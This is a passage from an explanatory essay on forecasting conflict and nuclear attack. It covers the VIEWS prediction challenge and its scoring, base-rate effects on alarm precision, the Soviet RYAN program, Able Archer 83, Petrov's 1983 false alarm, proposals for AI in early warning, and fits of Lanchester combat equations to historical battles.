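Scoring such a forecast takes more than checking whether a number was right. The contest's main measure was the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For a forecast *F* and an actual death toll *y*,

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

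Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the toll will be *x* or lower, and 1{*x* ≥ *y*} equals 1 if the true toll was *x* or lower and 0 if it was higher. For every possible toll, the formula squares the difference between these two values, then adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower is better. For a forecast that is just one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the true toll.

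*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) compares two forecasters using a score where lower is better. Forecaster A gives a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. Forecaster B gives even odds of no deaths or 120. If nobody dies, A scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 and B scores 0.5² × 120 = 30. If 101 people die, A scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 and B still scores 30. If the two outcomes are equally common, A averages 41.41 and B averages 30, so A does better on average only if the peaceful outcome is much more common than the deadly one.

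### What the contest found

The German foreign ministry paid for the contest. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, which ranged from simple summaries of each country's recent past to neural networks of the type behind language models. In June 2024 the teams handed in forecasts for every month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, again using only earlier data, so that a single unusual year would not decide the result.

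Entrants could see what had happened in those older years, so some of that information could have leaked into their forecasts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the contest article, includes a summary of one entry that describes its builders as choosing the settings that gave the best CRPS "in the test set". If that description is accurate, the entry's scores for those years partly reflect fitting to known outcomes. The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 cannot have this problem.

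The organisers compared the entries with several baselines. One forecasts zero deaths everywhere, and another repeats the last known month with a little random variation. A third, which the organisers named *Conflictology*, uses each country's monthly death counts from the last twelve months with data. It gives each count a probability of one in twelve and uses the same distribution for every month it forecasts. For the forecasts that began in July 2024, the twelve counts run from May 2023 to April 2024. If a country had eleven quiet months and one with 600 deaths, Conflictology gives a one-in-twelve chance of 600 deaths in each future month. Its expected total for a year therefore equals the total for those twelve months.

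The CRPS of these three baselines at the country level was as follows.

| Year | Zero everywhere | Last month repeated | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.13 | 20.17 | 14.48 |
| 2019 | 23.02 | 9.48 | 9.15 |
| 2020 | 32.04 | 23.70 | 21.34 |
| 2021 | 87.34 | 85.61 | 76.85 |
| 2022 | 120.97 | 131.02 | 124.00 |
| 2023 | 53.54 | 678.96 | 50.36 |
| All six years | 56.84 | 158.16 | 49.36 |

In the column for zero everywhere, the error for each country and month is the number of people who died there, so the score is the average number of deaths per country per month. Conflictology's score is 13 per cent lower over the six years. Repeating the last month works tolerably until a war ends. The forecast for 2023 used data up to October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was at its deadliest. The parties signed a ceasefire in early November, which is probably why that baseline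 was so inaccurate for that year.

The 2022 row shows the opposite weakness. In the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Conflictology did worse than a forecast of peace everywhere. Its twelve months of Ukrainian data came from the much smaller war in the Donbas, and its Afghan data from the final year of a war that ended in August 2021.

Even so, PRIO reported in February 2025, with the forecast year still running, that Conflictology led the rankings both for countries and for the fine grid. Two statistical models, one by Randahl and Vegelius and one by Brandt, were close behind at the country level. None of the thirteen teams, with their hundred columns of data and their neural networks, was then ahead of a rule simple enough to apply by hand. The organisers had added Conflictology late, on the advice of the scoring committee, and did not count it as a competitor. They credited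 Drauz and Becker, a team from Karlsruhe, with entering a model built on the same idea from the start.

The complex models did better in the final evaluation on the fine grid, where the Munich team's entries ranked first among all contributions. That ranking excludes the organisers' baselines, so it does not by itself show that the Munich models beat Conflictology in 2024–25, though they had done so in all six earlier years. The team's main model also beat a forecast of zero in each of those six years, by as much as 12 per cent in 2019 but by less than 2 per cent in 2021 and only about 1 per cent in 2022, the two deadliest years on the grid.

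Mittermaier and colleagues argue that these margins understate the real difference. More than 99 per cent of the squares are at peace in any month, so even a large improvement in the few violent ones barely changes the average. They tested this with simulated forecasts of known quality and concluded that small gaps in the score reflect sizeable differences in quality. Their models also clearly beat the baselines when they looked only at countries and years that had some violence. Their argument seems right, but their model's CRPS rose and fell almost exactly with the number of people killed across the six years (the correlation was 0.99998), so the model had done very little to reduce the error in the worst years.

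### Why the models miss the start of a war

The best predictor of violence next month is violence this month. Wars tend to continue, and they tend to return to places that have had them before. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) trained a neural network only on the pattern of past violence in space and time, without political or economic data. The network had higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which used many more inputs, on all three types of violence that UCDP records. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the places that turn violent above those that don't. VIEWS has changed since 2020, so the result is weak evidence of which system is better today, but it does suggest that most of the accuracy comes from the history of violence.

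A model that relies on past violence for its accuracy has no basis for predicting war in a country that has had none. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) states that such models cannot predict when new conflicts will start or when existing ones will end. Some of the contest's entries have this limit built in. According to their summaries, the Drauz and Becker model cannot predict any change in trend, and another entry from Karlsruhe, by Bodentien and Rüter, cannot predict the outbreak of a conflict. Conflictology led the contest in February 2025 even though it gives war a probability of exactly zero in any country that has gone twelve months without a conflict death.

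CRPS gives a limited penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, while the log score gives an infinite one. The organisers also used a modified log score, in which they sorted death tolls into eleven bins and added a small amount to each so that no penalty could be infinite.

Facts about poverty or government help a model separate risky countries from safe ones, as PITF found, but they change too slowly to show when a war will start. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their models were much better at forecasting where people would die than when. In one square in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of the simulated outcomes for 2018 were zero deaths, but serious violence followed. Elsewhere, the models forecast a raised risk for a whole cluster of squares around a conflict, but only some of those squares had any deaths.

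*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) shows the same blurring in VIEWS. For the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares reached that level. The forecast map resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. Schincariol's model searches for past conflicts with a similar shape and projects what followed them. It forecast more than seven deaths in each of eight squares, but it also needs recent violence nearby to start from.

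The way researchers score models makes this worse, and a little algebra shows why. Take a peaceful country with a probability *p* of a war that would kill *D* people next month. A forecaster who must give a single number *x* between 0 and *D* can expect an error of

(1 − *p*)*x* + *p*(*D* − *x*) = *pD* + (1 − 2*p*)*x*

When the probability of war, *p*, is below one half, a forecast of *x* = 0 gives the smallest error. A model trained to minimise this error will therefore forecast peace in every country where war is less likely than not, even where the risk is 40 per cent.

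Asking for probabilities removes the reason to hide the risk, since forecasters get the best expected CRPS by reporting the probabilities they believe. But the improvement in score is tiny. If a country has a probability *p* of suffering *D* deaths and otherwise suffers none, a forecast of certain peace scores *pD* on average, and an honest one scores *pD*(1 − *p*). With a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths, that is 1.2 against 1.188. If a much better model could show that all the danger in a hundred such countries lay in ten of them, at 10 per cent each, the average score would improve only to 1.08. A forecaster can gain far more by getting the level right in a single large ongoing war, so a team that wants to win will put its effort there. Hegre and colleagues knew of the problem, and they scored raw deaths instead of logarithms partly to reward models that forecast more than zero.

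Some evidence suggests that forecasters can do better than this. In the earlier contest, teams had to predict changes in the number of deaths, rather than the number itself, for October 2020 to March 2021. Most entries did worse on the common measures than a baseline that forecast no change. A few beat it, which Vesco and colleagues took as a sign that there is some warning of change a few months ahead. One team in the later contest looked for that warning in newspapers by measuring how much coverage each of fifteen topics received. So far, these methods have not made onsets as predictable as continuing wars.

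### The forecast for 2026

In late 2025 the VIEWS team published its forecast for the coming year, and it shows both the strength and the weakness. PRIO's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025) names the ten countries with the highest expected deaths in state-based conflict, which the table groups by region:

| Region | Expected deaths in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Europe | Ukraine 28,300 |
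| Middle East | Palestine/Israel 7,700; Syria 1,400; Yemen 1,300 |
| Africa | Sudan 4,300; Nigeria 1,900; Ethiopia 1,800; Somalia 1,700; Burkina Faso 1,200 |
| South Asia | Pakistan 2,000 |

PRIO cites a strong record for such lists, which correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries for 2024 and six for 2023. However, the list changes little from year to year, so copying the previous year's ten would also get many right, though PRIO does not report how many.

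The forecast numbers look low. UCDP had already recorded 59,600 deaths in Ukraine in 2025 when the forecast came out, more than twice the 28,300 forecast for all of 2026. PRIO explains that the model allows for the war ending and that VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative. The first explanation can't account for much of the gap. If deaths continued at the 2025 rate until the war stopped, an average of 28,300 would require a better than even chance that it stopped on New Year's Day. Most of the gap probably comes from the conservative lean. This matters to anyone who uses the forecast to plan hospital beds or ammunition, because the average for the largest war in the table was far below that war's most recent death toll.

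The list does not include Iran, yet the United States was at war with it within three months. On 27 February 2026, ACLED's analysts warned in a *Q&A* (2026) of the looming threat of a US attack. ACLED (2026) counted 1,347 deaths in Iran in the first 32 days of the war that followed.

Iran's absence from the VIEWS list does not mean that VIEWS forecast zero deaths there. The list has only ten places, and the tenth is Burkina Faso with 1,200 deaths, so the forecast for Iran was presumably between zero and about 1,200. If so, deaths in the war passed the forecast for the whole year in roughly the first month. ACLED compiles its own data on political violence, while VIEWS forecasts UCDP's count of state-based deaths, but this difference is unlikely to account for the forecast's error in a war of this kind.

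The model could have forecast an average below 1,200 deaths for Iran without ruling the war out. A 2 per cent chance of a war with 50,000 deaths and a 98 per cent chance of peace gives an average of 1,000, which would still have kept Iran off the list. Readers cannot tell from a list of averages whether the model gave the war any chance.

The comparison with ACLED's analysts is also unfair, because they wrote on the eve of the war, while the VIEWS forecast used data that ended months earlier. VIEWS issues a new forecast every month, so a fairer comparison would use the last one before the attack. The analysts could also use news that reaches the VIEWS models late or not at all, such as US threats that week.

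Conflictology would have given a much stronger warning. Iran and Israel had fought a short war in June 2025, so one of the previous twelve months had seen heavy fighting. The rule would therefore have put the chance of another such month at one in twelve for each month of the coming year. If the months are treated as independent, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − (11/12)<sup>12</sup>, or about 65 per cent. But the rule would have given the same 65 per cent to any country with one such month in the previous twelve, whether or not the conflict was over. A year earlier, before the June war, the previous twelve months included no fighting on that scale, so the rule would have given no warning of it.

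## Predicting events that are rare or have never happened

Most warning systems turn a probability into a yes or no. The forecaster chooses a *threshold*, such as 5 per cent, and raises an alarm for every country above it. How much an official should trust the alarm depends on the quality of the model and on how rare the event is, but published scores often don't account for rarity.

### Five wars in a thousand country-years

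A hypothetical model covers 200 countries for five years, or 1,000 country-years. Wars begin in five of those country-years, and the model raises an alarm for four of them, so its *sensitivity*, the share of real onsets it flags, is 80 per cent. Its *specificity*, the share of country-years without an onset in which it raises no alarm, is 95 per cent. The other 5 per cent of those 995 country-years are about 50 false alarms.

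| | War began | No war began | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| No alarm | 1 | 945 | 946 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that were right, here 949 out of 1,000, or about 95 per cent. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.5 per cent accurate. *Precision* is the share of alarms that were right, here 4 out of 54, or about 7 per cent. A seller could truthfully call this model 95 per cent accurate, and an official might think this means a flagged country has a 95 per cent chance of war.

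The alarms still provide some information. A war begins in 0.5 per cent of all country-years and in 7 per cent of the flagged ones, so war is about 14 times as likely to begin in a flagged country as in the average one. That may justify sending a mediator or assigning another analyst, but few governments would move an army on a 7 per cent chance.

The general formula uses the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens in the whole class of comparable cases. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*,

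precision = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

Researchers can raise a model's precision without improving the model by testing it on a sample with a higher proportion of wars. In a sample like the Political Instability Task Force's, with three stable countries for each crisis, a model with 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity has a precision of 57 per cent. With five onsets per 1,000 country-years, the same model's precision is 2 per cent. The task force's crises were more common than this lower rate, so the precision of its alarms in ordinary use would lie between the two figures.

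### Once in ten thousand periods

Suppose the first model, with 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, is used to warn of an event that happens once in 10,000 periods. Over that time it would produce on average 0.8 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 626 would be right. If each period is a day, the staff would get a false alarm roughly every twenty days for 27 years, and the model would still have a one in five chance of missing the real event.

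Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would barely help, because false alarms would still outnumber correct ones by 500 to 1. For half the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to reach about 99.992 per cent. By the rule of three, a staff could be confident of that figure only after about 37,500 days, or more than a century, without a false alarm.

A second source of evidence helps much more. In the odds form of the formula, each alarm multiplies the odds of a real event by *s* / (1 − *c*), which is 16 for this model. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and become 16 to 9,999 after one alarm. If a second, equally good system also raises an alarm, they become 256 to 9,999, a probability of about 2.5 per cent. Alarms from a third and a fourth such system raise the probability to 29 and then 87 per cent. This works only if the systems make their mistakes independently, because four programs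 that read the same faulty sensor provide no more evidence than one.

The starting odds matter just as much. If leaders already think there is a one in ten chance of attack, the same alarm raises their estimate to 64 per cent. Anything that persuades them beforehand that an attack is likely therefore changes how they interpret every later alarm.

### Moving the threshold

A forecaster can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more wars. The table shows how this might affect the invented model with 1,000 country-years and five onsets.

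| Threshold | Onsets caught | Onsets missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 0 | 299 | 2% |
| Middle | 4 | 1 | 50 | 7% |
| High | 2 | 3 | 5 | 29% |

All three rows describe the same model with the same information. The best row depends on how much harm a missed war and a false alarm would each do, which a forecaster cannot learn from the data.

Researchers often compare models by the *area under the ROC curve*, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen onset a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet case. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The measure is useful for choosing between models, but it does not depend on the base rate, so a score of 0.9 looks equally good whether the event happens once in 200 cases or once in 10,000.

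The threshold is also unreliable when the data include only a few wars, because a single memorable surprise can determine it for decades. The low threshold in the table catches all five onsets because the forecaster lowered it until it caught the one that was hardest to detect. Without that war in the data, the forecaster might have stopped at the middle threshold.

### An attack with no precedent

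No country has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed country. Someone building a model to predict one can estimate the model's specificity, which is the share of days without an attack on which it correctly gives no warning. They can't estimate its sensitivity, the share of attacks it detects, because there have been no attacks to test it on. They also have to base the pattern it looks for on other kinds of events.

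The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, built such a model in the mid-1970s and had it running before the end of the decade. The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote after more than 75 interviews. In the censored version that the US government released in 2015, many of the sources for the passages on the model are blacked out. The Board also often writes "reportedly".

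The KGB called the program VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", but most historians call it RYAN. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive overall superiority, so they set out to measure how far behind the Soviet Union was. The program combined about 40,000 weighted items of data. Its builders reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves.

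The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against a US first strike |
| 45 | The program's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

KGB officers had at first hoped that technical progress would raise the Soviet score. It fell instead, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, learned of this in monthly reports. If the score dropped below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored sentence, a pre-emptive Soviet attack would follow within a few weeks. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score, and could not establish how much the score influenced its members. But it suspected that a model that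 put numbers on a confusing situation would appeal to these leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers.

The score had two serious weaknesses. First, it measured strength, and its users had to assume that American strength would lead to an American attack. The best available test of that assumption came in the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and did not use them against a much weaker Soviet Union. A defender of the model could reply that a few slow bombers could not have won such a war in a single strike, as missiles perhaps could. This disagreement can't be settled because no attack ever happened. Second, for the same reason, nobody could say whether the danger line belonged at 40 or 30, or whether there should be one at all.

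The other weakness was the weight given to the labour pool and currency reserves. These matter in a four-year war because they determine how many tanks a country can build, but they have little to do with whether missiles already in their silos can destroy an enemy in half an hour. The builders had data from one enormous war and applied it to a kind of war that differed in almost every respect.

That war had also begun with a surprise. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, after Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings, and destroyed much of the Red Army within weeks. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, concludes that memories of this attack influenced how Moscow saw the threat and how it ran RYAN. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, wrote in 1982 that surprise had played "a certain role" in the Second World War and had since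 become far more important. In 1984 his deputy, Sergei Akhromeyev, reportedly compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before the German invasion. The failure to anticipate that invasion probably helps explain why later Soviet leaders preferred a low threshold for warnings and accepted the false alarms that came with it.

### Blood drives and slaughterhouses

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. RYAN became an urgent task for agents abroad as well as for a computer. A new KGB unit had only until November to decide what the agents should look for, and some officers in the field blamed the rush for a badly designed list of signs.

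In the part of the list that the Board reproduces, agents were to watch the president's airborne command post, the flow of gold on Wall Street, and the movement of jewellery and rare paintings. The London station later received orders to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never required before. Moscow estimated that NATO would need seven to ten days between a preliminary decision to attack and the strike.

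Officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent what Moscow asked for. One reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station sent a top-priority cable, marked as strategically important, about a cruise missile exercise that its officers had read about in a British newspaper. Reports like these reached Moscow without context or sources and confirmed its fears, so it asked for more.

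By the odds formula, such reports were very weak evidence of an attack. A sign multiplies the odds of an attack by how often the sign appears before attacks, divided by how often it appears in ordinary times. British hospitals hold blood drives all the time, so even if every attack followed one, the multiplier would be close to 1. Hundreds of such reports should have left the estimate almost unchanged. The reports were also not independent, because Moscow's list determined what all the stations sent in.

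### The war scare of November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practise the release of nuclear weapons. That year NATO tested new procedures and simulated moving its forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Soviet intelligence always watched the exercise, but it reacted much more strongly than usual in 1983. Warsaw Pact aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and from 4 to 10 November the air forces suspended almost all other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

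The Board concluded that some Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Soviet war plans assumed that NATO would attack out of a large exercise, and the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for its own invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. But US intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, and the Board acknowledged that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge".

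At the time, US intelligence agencies judged that Moscow had no real fear of war. In December 1983 the CIA described Moscow as "playing up the 'war danger'", in an analysis since published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. A formal estimate in May 1984 reached the same conclusion. The Board criticised the estimate for explaining away contrary evidence. It also said that analysts who must give one firm answer tend to underestimate change, because the safest prediction is that tomorrow will be like today.

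Historians still disagree about whether the 1983 war scare was real. The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for twelve years to have the Board's report released, presented it as proof that the scare was real. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact and concluded that the story of a near-war is wrong. Miles argues that RYAN was a small research project in November 1983 and for years afterward, so it cannot have set off a crisis. He traces most of the evidence to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow during the exercise, but none of the documents he smuggled out links the exercise to RYAN.

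Miles quotes Andropov telling the head of East Germany's secret police in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Russian memoirs of the period barely mention Able Archer and describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983 as the dangerous moment. Most of the KGB and East German files on RYAN described in the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* do not deal with the exercise at all.

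Western intelligence observed the Soviet alert directly, but the evidence that RYAN caused it is much weaker. The Board called the computer model a probable major factor in Soviet fears, but it had no access to Politburo records, and the archives Miles used do not include the KGB's own. The evidence of RYAN's effect on reporting is stronger, since the Board and Miles both describe an intelligence service gathering signs to support a conclusion its chiefs had already reached.

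Miles points out that there are so few nuclear near-misses that reinterpreting one changes how we understand the whole set. A modeller who wanted to use near-misses to make up for the lack of data on nuclear attacks would first have to decide whether NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise counts as a near-miss.

By late 1984 the expected attack had not come, and several of the leaders who feared it most had died or lost their posts. In January 1985 a KGB officer visiting from London tried to discuss RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with an expletive. But the programme still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities in 1989.

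### What Petrov relied on

Six weeks before Able Archer, a different Soviet system falsely indicated that an attack was already under way. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Oko satellites, which monitored American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The system indicated one missile, then four more, but the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

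Petrov judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He later gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since launching only five would leave the United States able to retaliate in full. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles once they rose above the horizon, showed nothing.

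The radar evidence was the strongest, because radar detects objects by the echo of its own radio waves, so the sunlight that caused the satellites' false alarm could not affect it. But by the Board's estimates, the radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of land-based American missiles and the satellites about 30, so an officer who waited for the radars lost the roughly 17 minutes that the satellites had added. Soviet leaders would then have had no more than about ten minutes to decide, and Andropov, by then the country's leader, had kidney failure.

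Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was good, but it rested on an untested assumption about American plans. It would have failed if Washington had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's command posts. RYAN's builders also had to assume how an attack would look, but they couldn't check their assumption as Petrov could check his against radar within minutes, because it predicted nothing specific enough.

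The case also does not show that one man alone prevented a nuclear war, since other officers and the country's leaders would have had to believe the warning and act on it. But those leaders had heard for two years that an attack was likely, and an alarm is much more convincing to people who already expect an attack.

### AI in nuclear early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning want to give the next duty officer better evidence than Petrov had. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which discusses the dangers of automated nuclear systems, describes the argument that AI could process far more sensor data and so reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Moving the alarm threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires new information or a better way of reading it.

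*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to remove false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other proposals are to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for odd patterns in the sensors' own readings, since faulty equipment has caused several past false alarms. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

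Unlike RYAN, these tasks have true cases to learn from. States test missiles and launch space rockets, and radars produce false tracks all the time, so engineers can measure both sensitivity and specificity. A rocket engine also obeys the same physics in a test as in an attack. The main gap is that an enemy might use decoys, jamming or a new missile that nobody has seen in a test. A new sensor has a similar problem because it has produced little data. Oko's satellites had fully covered the American missile fields only since 1983, so the early data used to train a program might not have included the kind of reflection that caused their false alarm.

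Agahi separates detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a real threat. That decision requires political and military context that AI systems may lack. The software can identify an object as a missile, but it cannot learn from examples whether the missile is a test, an accident or the start of a war, because the examples contain no such war.

When nuclear attacks are very rare, an alarm that gets past even a very good AI filter is still almost certainly false. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, an invented figure, and the sensors would always detect one. If officers get ten false alarms a year, about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If AI removes nine of the ten, about one in 1,000 is real. Officers benefit greatly from having far fewer false alarms, but each remaining alarm looks more convincing because it passed the filter. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial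 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that leaders see.

Some of that information will come from sources other than missile sensors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces and use AI to help interpret the incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network. Errors in ordinary military intelligence could then reach people making nuclear decisions.

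*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident in the spring of 2026 in which a US intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials looked into the report only when military aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board. Ships carrying such parts are extremely rare, so the report should have prompted a check of its source at once.

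In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin worry that AI will speed up escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb in a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to review its systems because AI is entering them before safeguards are in place. Many governments and experts already support a narrower rule, that a human must make any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

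*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) goes further and proposes a binding ban on AI in the nuclear launch process, even under human oversight. It argues that a rule requiring a human in the loop can leave out AI systems that only advise, although militaries have tested AI nuclear advisers for decades. RYAN would have satisfied such a rule because the computer only produced a score and the Politburo made every decision.

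## Combat models and wargames built on past battles

RYAN's builders used weights from the Second World War to judge whether an attack was coming, while combat models use past battles to predict what happens once fighting starts. These models need *coefficients*, numbers for how much damage a soldier, tank or missile does in a given time. Some coefficients come from test ranges and the rest from past battles.

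### Lanchester's square law

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known equations of combat in 1914. Many military models still compute losses with some version of them, according to *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001). Lanchester wanted to show why a modern army should concentrate its troops. In a fight with swords, each soldier faces one opponent at a time, and the extra soldiers on the larger side have to wait. With rifles, all the soldiers can fire at once, and several can aim at the same enemy.

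Let *A* and *B* be the numbers still fighting on each side. If each soldier of B disables *b* soldiers of A per day, and each soldier of A disables *a* soldiers of B, then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

We can find the winner by multiplying the equation for *A* by *aA* and the equation for *B* by *bB*. Both right-hand sides become −*abAB*, so *aA* d*A*/d*t* equals *bB* d*B*/d*t*. These are half the rates at which *aA*² and *bB*² change, so both quantities fall at the same rate, and the difference *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle.

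Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 700 equally good ones until one side has nobody left. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the difference is 1,000,000 − 490,000 = 510,000. When the smaller side reaches zero, the larger still has √510,000, or about 714 soldiers, having lost 286. If the smaller side's soldiers are twice as effective, the difference is only 20,000, and the larger side finishes with about 141. If they are 2.1 times as effective, the difference is −29,000, and the smaller side wins with about 118 soldiers left.

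A 5 per cent change in one coefficient has reversed a combat model's result, and nobody can measure an army's effectiveness that precisely before a war. Such an error doesn't matter when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, but then the commander hardly needs the model. *Experiments in Variable Resolution Combat Modeling* (Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal) compared models that always give the same result from the same inputs with models that include chance, and found that they disagreed most when the forces were almost even. Defence analysts often study forces that are nearly even, because budgets seldom pay for overwhelming superiority.

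The square law also makes the result depend on who fights whom, and when. Suppose the army of 1,000 splits into two halves, and the 700 attack one half before the other can help. They destroy it and have √(490,000 − 250,000), or about 490, left. The second half then beats the 490 but finishes with only 100 soldiers instead of 714, although the total numbers and the quality of the troops are the same as before. A model that applies the square law to the total numbers in a theatre of war would miss this. *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995) examines whether a square law that holds in each small sector also holds for the whole front. The answer depends on how quickly commanders learn what is happening, decide and move, compared with how long a breakthrough takes.

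Lanchester had a different equation for troops who fire into an area without aiming at individual enemies. Their hits depend on how many of them are firing and how many enemies are in the area, so each side's losses are proportional to *A* × *B*. The quantity *aA* − *bB* then stays constant, which is why analysts call this the *linear law*. The table applies both laws to the same 1,000 and 700 soldiers.

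| Effectiveness of the smaller side's soldiers | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Larger side wins, 714 left | Larger side wins, 300 left |
| 2 times | Larger side wins, 141 left | Smaller side wins, 200 left |
| 2.1 times | Smaller side wins, 118 left | Smaller side wins, 224 left |

In the middle row, the winner depends on which law the modeller uses. Real armies use aimed and unaimed fire together, so the modeller needs evidence from real battles to choose between the laws.

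### Fitting the laws to the Ardennes and Kursk

That evidence is scarce because it requires daily figures for both sides' strength and losses. Most older records give only the numbers at the start and the end, and an analyst can fit either law to those by picking suitable coefficients. Researchers finished detailed daily databases of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 in 1989 and of the Battle of Kursk, fought by German and Soviet tank armies in July 1943, in 1996. By then, armed forces had used models of this kind for decades.

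To fit the laws, an analyst calculates one strength figure for each side by weighting each tank, gun and armoured carrier and adding them to the number of soldiers. The general equation is d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*<sup>*p*</sup>*A*<sup>*q*</sup>, where *A* and *B* are the two sides' strengths. The square law has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. A computer searches for the values of *b*, *p* and *q* that best reproduce the recorded losses. The usual measure of fit is *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average daily loss every day.

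In *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, Bracken (1995) used data from ten days of a campaign that lasted more than a month and found that the linear law fitted. In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, Fricker (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Fricker's best fit was close to the *logarithmic law*, in which an army's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's.

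Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained that researchers with the same data kept reaching different answers because many combinations of coefficients fit about equally well, so small choices in handling the data decide which one fits best. None of the three laws fitted well or consistently better than the others, and no other law with constant coefficients fitted very well. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, put the *R*² values from that work at around 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk.

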